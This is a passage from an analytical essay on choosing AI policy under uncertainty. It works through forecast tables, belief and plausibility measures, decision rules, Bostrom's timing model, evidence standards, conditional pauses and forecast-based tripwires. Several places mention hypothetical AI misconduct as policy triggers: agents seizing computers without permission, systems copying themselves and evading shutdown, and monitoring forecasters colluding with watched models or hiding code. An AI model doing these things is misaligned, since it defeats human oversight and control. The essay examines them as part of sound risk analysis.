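| Present estimate | 10% if companies set their own pace | 6% if the United States slows alone |
| Reassuring result, by the end of 2028 | Companies' controls hold against their best agents in every outside test. | No Chinese company reaches a major new AI ability before an American one. |
| Chance of that result | 40% | 60% |
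| Estimate if it happens | 7% | 4% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 12% | 9% |
| What counts as a near miss | Agents control 100,000 computers without permission for a week. | A Chinese model is the best in the world for three months. |
| What would mean that nobody tried the policy | A law or treaty delays the leading models by more than six months. | American models improve as fast under the law as before it. |

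The estimates pass the consistency check because 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 12 is 10 and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 is 6. People who reject a warning should fill in a column too and say what would make them more worried.

Both results can be observed by 2028 whichever policy governments choose, so the forecasts can be checked without first trying a policy that either side fears. The two sides also need to name a judge they both trust, because by then they may disagree about whether a new Chinese ability is major.

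## Choosing a policy when the estimates stay far apart

Even after careful questioning, a government's forecasters may give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration did. The government can't avoid a choice by waiting for them to agree, because waiting lets companies keep building AI at the present pace. It can ask how much evidence supports each estimate, then choose a policy by a rule it can defend to people on both sides.

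### Reporting ignorance as well as probability

An expert's estimate of a 25 percent risk of catastrophe may rest on a great deal of evidence or on almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for two more numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100 percent minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

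Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces you haven't seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank.

| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | One face in six certainly has one. | 17% |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | One of the three faces you have seen has one. | 33% |
| How far is a star still possible? (Plausibility) | Four faces in six might have one. | 67% |

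The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance. If you looked at the die's other faces, all three answers would become the same number.

For a catastrophe, Lohn uses three numbers that add up to 1. C is the expert's certainty that it will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

An expert with the numbers [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both put the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent. For the first expert, Belief and Plausibility are also 25 percent. This expert claims to know everything relevant, so the only uncertainty left is chance, as in the roll of a die whose faces are all known. For the second, Belief is 0.1 percent and Plausibility is 99.7 percent, because this expert has seen almost no evidence either way.

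More research won't change the first expert's estimate, so a policymaker has no reason to wait for it before deciding. The second expert's estimate could move close to 0 or 100 percent after a few good experiments, which is a reason to fund them and to avoid policies that are hard to undo.

Lohn also shows that two groups can have the same Belief even if their probabilities are 250 times apart. With [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], the probability is 0.1 percent, and with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], it is 25 percent. People with these views would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against one. An organiser could find this out by also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Someone who warns that China would dominate after a slowdown should have to answer both questions too.

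The method has a problem when an analyst combines several experts' answers, because the result can depend heavily on an assumption about what the experts meant. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each answer as ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent, because both have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the analyst treats the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is roughly a tenth of that, 3 or 4 percent depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

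One of those rules, Dempster's, can also give absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor thinks a patient has a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another thinks the patient has a 99 percent chance of concussion and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards every pair of diagnoses that contradict each other, which leaves only the tumour and gives it a probability of 100 percent.

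Lohn accepts that these are important shortcomings, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice with them. Such answers are also hard to score. If an expert gives a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show that the expert was wrong.

### Why a choice still implies odds

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, reply that people reveal a probability when they act. Someone who pays 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Lohn's die shows a star is acting as if the chance of a star is at least 40 percent. A gambler who doesn't know what to think can refuse to buy or sell the ticket, but a government has to either slow AI development or let it continue, and each choice makes sense only for some probabilities of catastrophe.

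Lohn's formula for probability also has a hidden assumption that the odds start out even. In Bayesian terms, it multiplies those odds by C/N, which for the second expert turns 1:1 into 1:3, or 25 percent. But someone who started at 1 percent, because catastrophes on this scale are rare, would end up at about 0.3 percent with the same evidence. When experts know so little, their probabilities depend mostly on the odds they started with.

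A government can't avoid using odds, as the Bayesian says, but Lohn is right that odds alone don't show whether more research would help. Officials should therefore ask for probabilities to help them choose a policy, and for the gap between Belief and Plausibility to help them decide how hard to look for more evidence.

### Three rules on one table

Suppose forecasters agree on what each policy would do in two possible situations, but disagree about which situation the world is in. The table shows invented probabilities of disaster, meaning either loss of control or domination by a rival.

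| | AI is hard to control and the rival is far behind | AI is easier to control and the rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 20% | 2% |
| Slowing | 8% | 10% |

One rule is to choose the policy with the lower expected risk. If the first situation has probability p, the risk is 2 + 18p percent from continuing and 10 − 2p percent from slowing. Slowing is therefore safer if the first situation is more than 40 percent likely. Forecasters who put it at 50 and 90 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because slowing is safer on either estimate. A minister who has these numbers and still prefers to continue is acting as if the first situation is less than 40 percent likely.

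A second rule, called maximin, is to choose the policy with the better worst case. The worst case is a 20 percent risk for continuing and a 10 percent risk for slowing, so this rule favors slowing. The third rule is to choose the policy with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is how much riskier a policy turns out to be than the best one for that situation. The maximum regret is 12 percentage points for continuing, in the first situation, and 8 for slowing, in the second, so this rule also favors slowing.

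If a close rival is more dangerous than the forecasters thought, so that slowing carries a 15 percent risk in the second situation instead of 10 percent, the rules no longer lead to the same policy.

| Rule | If slowing carries a 10% risk there | If it carries a 15% risk there |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected risk | Slowing, if the first situation is more than 40% likely | Slowing, if it is more than 52% likely |
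| Better worst case | Slowing (10% against 20%) | Slowing (15% against 20%) |
| Smaller maximum regret | Slowing (8 points against 12) | Continuing (12 points against 13) |

Two people can accept every number in the second version and still choose different policies without misreading the evidence, because one wants to avoid the worst case and the other wants to avoid making the bigger mistake.

Maximin is flawed because it ignores how likely the worst case is. In the first version of the table, maximin would still select slowing if the first situation had only a 1 percent chance, even though the expected risk would then be 10 percent from slowing and 2.2 percent from continuing.

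A less obvious flaw in the regret rule is that adding an option it would never select can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone adds a third option to the second version, such as shutting down every American data centre, with a 1 percent risk in the first situation and a 30 percent risk in the second. The shutdown has a regret of 28 points in the second situation, so the rule would not select it. But the best possible result in the first situation is now 1 percent, which gives continuing a regret of 19 points there. The maximum regret for slowing is still 13, so the rule now selects slowing. An advocate of slowing could therefore get that result just by adding the shutdown to the list.

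When nobody knows which of the two situations is real, people could treat them as equally likely, but the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. With two equally likely situations, slowing is safer in the first version of the table (a 9 percent risk, against 11 percent for continuing), and continuing is slightly safer in the second (11 percent, against 11.5 percent for slowing). If people split the second situation in two, according to whether the rival is stealing American models, and give all three situations an equal chance, continuing becomes safer in both versions.

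The table also leaves out two combinations. The more important one is a world where AI is hard to control and the rival is close, which may be the worst case under either policy. Anyone who uses maximin for a real decision has to include it.

### Precaution against both dangers

Supporters of a slowdown sometimes appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires a government to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do serious harm. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, rejects this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Applied to AI, it forbids continuing, because people might lose control of AI, and also slowing, because a rival might take the lead.

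Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower kind of precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. One reason is that people often underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Another is that politicians delay when voters would pay for a precaution now and benefit only in the distant future. But he doesn't recommend maximin for ordinary regulation. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" in general because it is likely to make people worse off.

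It is most attractive under Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks such cases are real. He cites Jon Elster, who said one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would act on the number.

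For these cases Sunstein uses three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. With A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about how likely each outcome is and don't badly need the extra $50, you should choose B. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, or else people could justify any precaution by inventing a disaster.

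The AI dispute at least partly meets the first condition, but it has no equivalent of B. Continuing and slowing can both end in disaster, so the choice is more like one between two options that might each get you shot. Their worst outcomes are about equally bad, so maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, gives no answer. It did give one in the table above, but only because the forecasters had agreed on the probabilities within each situation.

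The second condition is also in doubt. Sunstein warns against maximin when avoiding the worst case would be very costly, create new risks of unknown size, or give up the chance of a "miracle", an extraordinarily large benefit. Critics of a slowdown think it would do all three. Its supporters can reply that extinction would rule out the miracle while a delay would only postpone it, which is a good reply if the delay ends.

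Sunstein offers a more modest method for cases where people know the range of possible benefits. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody can say which figure is more likely. The same method settles the AI question if every serious estimate is on the same side of the 40 percent threshold, but not if some are at 10 percent and others at 90.

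### Looking for a policy that survives being wrong

A government choosing between two bad policies can also look for a better one. This is the aim of robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test a policy against many combinations of assumptions, find the ones under which it fails, change the policy to fix those failures, and test it again.

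Slowing fails in the first version of the table when the rival is close. Its supporters could add the clause suggested earlier, which suspends the limit if a Chinese company comes within three months of the leaders. Suppose the clause slightly reduces safety when the rival is not close, because of false alarms, but removes most of the extra danger when the rival is close.

| | Hard to control, rival far behind | Easier to control, rival close | Worst case | Maximum regret |
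|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 20% | 2% | 20% | 12 points |
| Slowing | 8% | 10% | 10% | 8 points |
| Slowing, with the clause | 9% | 4% | 9% | 2 points |

The amended policy has the lowest expected risk whenever the first situation is between 15 and 86 percent likely. It also has the best worst case and the smallest regret. Most people who disagreed about the odds could now support the same law.

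The next test should be of the clause itself, since it works only if somebody notices the rival catching up. Suppose that when nobody notices, the risk in the second situation goes back to 10 percent. If the first situation has a 40 percent chance, the amended law is still safer than both alternatives as long as officials notice more than 11 percent of the time. If it has only a 20 percent chance, they have to notice more than 87.5 percent of the time, or continuing is safer. The dispute has moved from the nature of AI to how well American intelligence tracks Chinese laboratories, which Congress can investigate.

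Another way to allow for error is to prefer policies that a government can reverse. Suppose the first situation is 40 percent likely, so that continuing and slowing have the same expected risk of 9.2 percent. Suppose also that the government will find out in a year which situation it is in, and can then switch. If it slows first and switches after learning that the rival is close, the risk in that situation is 3 percent. If it continues first and switches after learning that AI is hard to control, the risk in that situation is 14 percent, because companies will have built stronger systems by then. The expected risk is 5.0 percent if it starts by slowing and 6.8 percent if it starts by continuing.

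This argument assumes that the United States could make up most of the ground it lost during the year. If it couldn't, and the 3 percent were 8 percent, the expected risk from slowing first would be 8.0 percent and continuing first would be better. Each side says the other's mistake would be permanent. Supporters of a slowdown say that nobody can recall a dangerous system once it has spread, while opponents say that a lost lead or a ruined industry may never come back. These are factual claims that a government should investigate before calling either policy the cautious one.

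### Bostrom's argument for a short, late pause

The tables so far include only disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, also counts the people who will die of other causes before it is built. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them.

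He first compares launching it now with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, that would become about 1,400 years. If launching kills everybody with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is dangerous too, since on average people have a chance of about 2.5 percent a year of dying in the meantime. If the risk from launching now is p, and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

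(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50 percent.

| How much the risk falls each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
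| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait makes the most sense when research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If research barely progresses, people die during the wait for almost no benefit, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is fast enough to finish the work soon.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before companies deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. With this assumption, many versions of his model recommend moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for a few months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like the 2023 proposal to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, this advice may fail because nobody recognises the moment in time.

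The models' conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. The models include only people alive today, so the only loss from extinction is those people's remaining years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this ignores future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work put at the centre. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall.

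This choice greatly affects the result of the decision table. Suppose a three-year limit delays superintelligence by three years. In Bostrom's model, about 7 percent of people die in that time. If we count those deaths the same as deaths in a catastrophe, we add 7 points to both figures for slowing, and slowing is then the better policy only if the first situation is more than 75 percent likely, rather than 40 percent. If we also count future generations, a catastrophe becomes so much worse than a delay that the threshold falls almost back to 40 percent. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still need very different amounts of evidence to support a slowdown.

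Bostrom doesn't treat his models as policy advice, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. One that exempts national security may push research into military laboratories. A temporary pause may become permanent. He prefers that a leading company pause and use its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thinks that lead is currently only a few months.

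### How much evidence to demand

Many people who oppose strict AI laws say they are waiting for evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. That year, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

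Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard can stop governments from collecting the evidence they say they need. Companies hold most of the relevant information and have little reason to publish information that embarrasses them. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time, so that record was very weak evidence of safety.

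Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research, and that the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument for waiting is wrong.

The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering the largest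 models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025 they found that only one of the 15, a government institute that studies AI, was fully in place at the national level in the United States. California has since required safety plans and incident reports.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group didn't say what regulators should do about these measures. Both groups would require less evidence for a law that commits a country to little.

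The regrets from the decision table turn this into a formula. The probability at which a government should act is

regret from acting needlessly / (regret from acting needlessly + regret from failing to act).

For the three-year limit, the threshold is 8/(8 + 12), or 40 percent. By slowing companies slightly, a reporting law might add 0.1 points of risk if AI is easy to control, and it might remove 1 point if AI is hard to control. Its threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. People who think there is a 20 percent chance that AI is hard to control should oppose the limit and support the reporting law.

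Supporters can still overestimate what process rules achieve. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration practically negligible, which is plausible. But Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that a company could easily game a required risk report if it wanted to, and that tests and audits aren't worth much without consequences. If the reporting law removed only 0.1 points of risk because companies filled in forms without telling regulators anything, its threshold would rise to 50 percent.

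The same standard has to apply to the warning against slowing. Export controls on chips are a substantive policy, and one that is fairly hard to reverse, since they encourage China to build an industry that will outlast them. Someone who demands strong evidence of danger before limiting American companies should also demand strong evidence that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic before supporting strict controls. They can consistently accept weaker evidence in one case only if they can show that a mistake there would do less harm.

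### Pauses that wait for a warning sign

Under a conditional pause, the government passes a law before there is direct evidence of danger, but companies have to stop only if a specified warning sign appears. For example, they might have to stop training stronger models if outside testers find that a system can copy itself and evade shutdown. They could resume once they had shown that their safeguards work.

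People who disagree about the danger can both support such a law. Someone who gives the warning sign a 5 percent chance of appearing by 2030 expects the law to impose almost no burden, while someone who gives it a 60 percent chance expects the law to matter a great deal. If the pause comes, researchers will have more powerful models to study than they would have had in an immediate pause. Congress will also have voted already, so the country won't lose a year negotiating after the sign appears.

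The main objection is that the sign may come too late or never appear. Bostrom models a simple version of this problem, in which a decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system that would cause a catastrophe with probability r fails each test with probability r. If we ignore the improvements between tests, a system with an 80 percent risk has only a 0.03 percent chance of passing five in a row. But a system with a 20 percent risk has a 33 percent chance of passing all five, and one with a 10 percent risk has a 59 percent chance. Such tests would catch a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and a government would want to know which it faced.

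Even so, a policy that responds to weak tests does better in his model than a fixed date, because it allows an earlier launch after a run of passes and requires a longer wait after failures. He adds that this holds only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

That willingness is hard to judge when nobody has stated the condition. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be good if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: the benefits of AI, his confidence that people can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Only the last would disappear if they all joined,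 so his answer would show whether he mainly objects to falling behind or to pausing at all.

The objections about spare computing power and foreign rivals also apply to a conditional pause. A company near the threshold may hide what its models can do. Lawmakers therefore have to specify who runs the tests, how much access the testers get and what happens if a foreign rival doesn't stop.

### Forecasts as a tripwire

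A warning sign based on what models can already do may appear after the danger has begun. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasts instead. A government or independent agency would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading company. Each forecaster would regularly estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's plans went ahead. If the probability exceeded a set level, development would pause and people would carry out a thorough audit. The pause would end when the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

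Abaluck's sample question is precise enough for a betting site: if OpenAI offers GPT-7 to outside developers before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, will an incident in which the model played a substantial part kill at least a million people by June 2029? The forecast applies only if OpenAI does this, so a pause that prevents the disaster wouldn't make it wrong.

The design depends on forecasters that nobody has yet shown to be good enough. According to Abaluck's analysis, the best AI models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. He would first test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores, and use superforecasters alongside them until the models catch up. But skill at one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another, as the record on old nuclear forecasts showed.

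He raises several other objections himself. The forecasting models might collude with the models they watch, so he would use models from different makers and not tell companies which ones. Companies might hide information, so he proposes audits and heavy penalties. A forecaster built on one company's model could leak another's secrets, so it would have to run in a sealed environment and release only its probabilities, keeping its reasons confidential for regulators. He doesn't think anyone can entirely prevent advanced models from hiding code.

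Setting the threshold may be the hardest part. Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action, but leaves the right level for later work. A low threshold can produce false alarms when forecasts are noisy. If the forecast for a harmless project has a 2 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in error each week, and the errors are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. Requiring several high forecasts in a row would prevent most false alarms, but would delay the response to a real danger.

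Abaluck also concedes that these forecasts show that some action is needed but not which one, which is a serious weakness in a rule that makes a pause automatic. Suppose the tripwire is set at a 10 percent risk from continuing. In the decision table, continuing reaches that level when the first situation is 44 percent likely. But in the version where slowing carries a 15 percent risk when the rival is close, slowing is safer only if the first situation is more than 52 percent likely. If the true probability were 48 percent, the tripwire would stop development and raise the risk from 10.6 to 11.6 percent. A better trigger would compare forecasts of the risk under both policies, with forecasters asked to assume in each case that someone imposes the policy.

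The same law could include a tripwire for the opposite danger, lifting the limit if forecasters give China a high chance of taking the lead while the limit is in force. Both tripwires might be crossed at once if AI proves hard to control while China is close to taking the lead. Congress would have to decide in advance which takes priority, or require the president to offer China a treaty if both are crossed.
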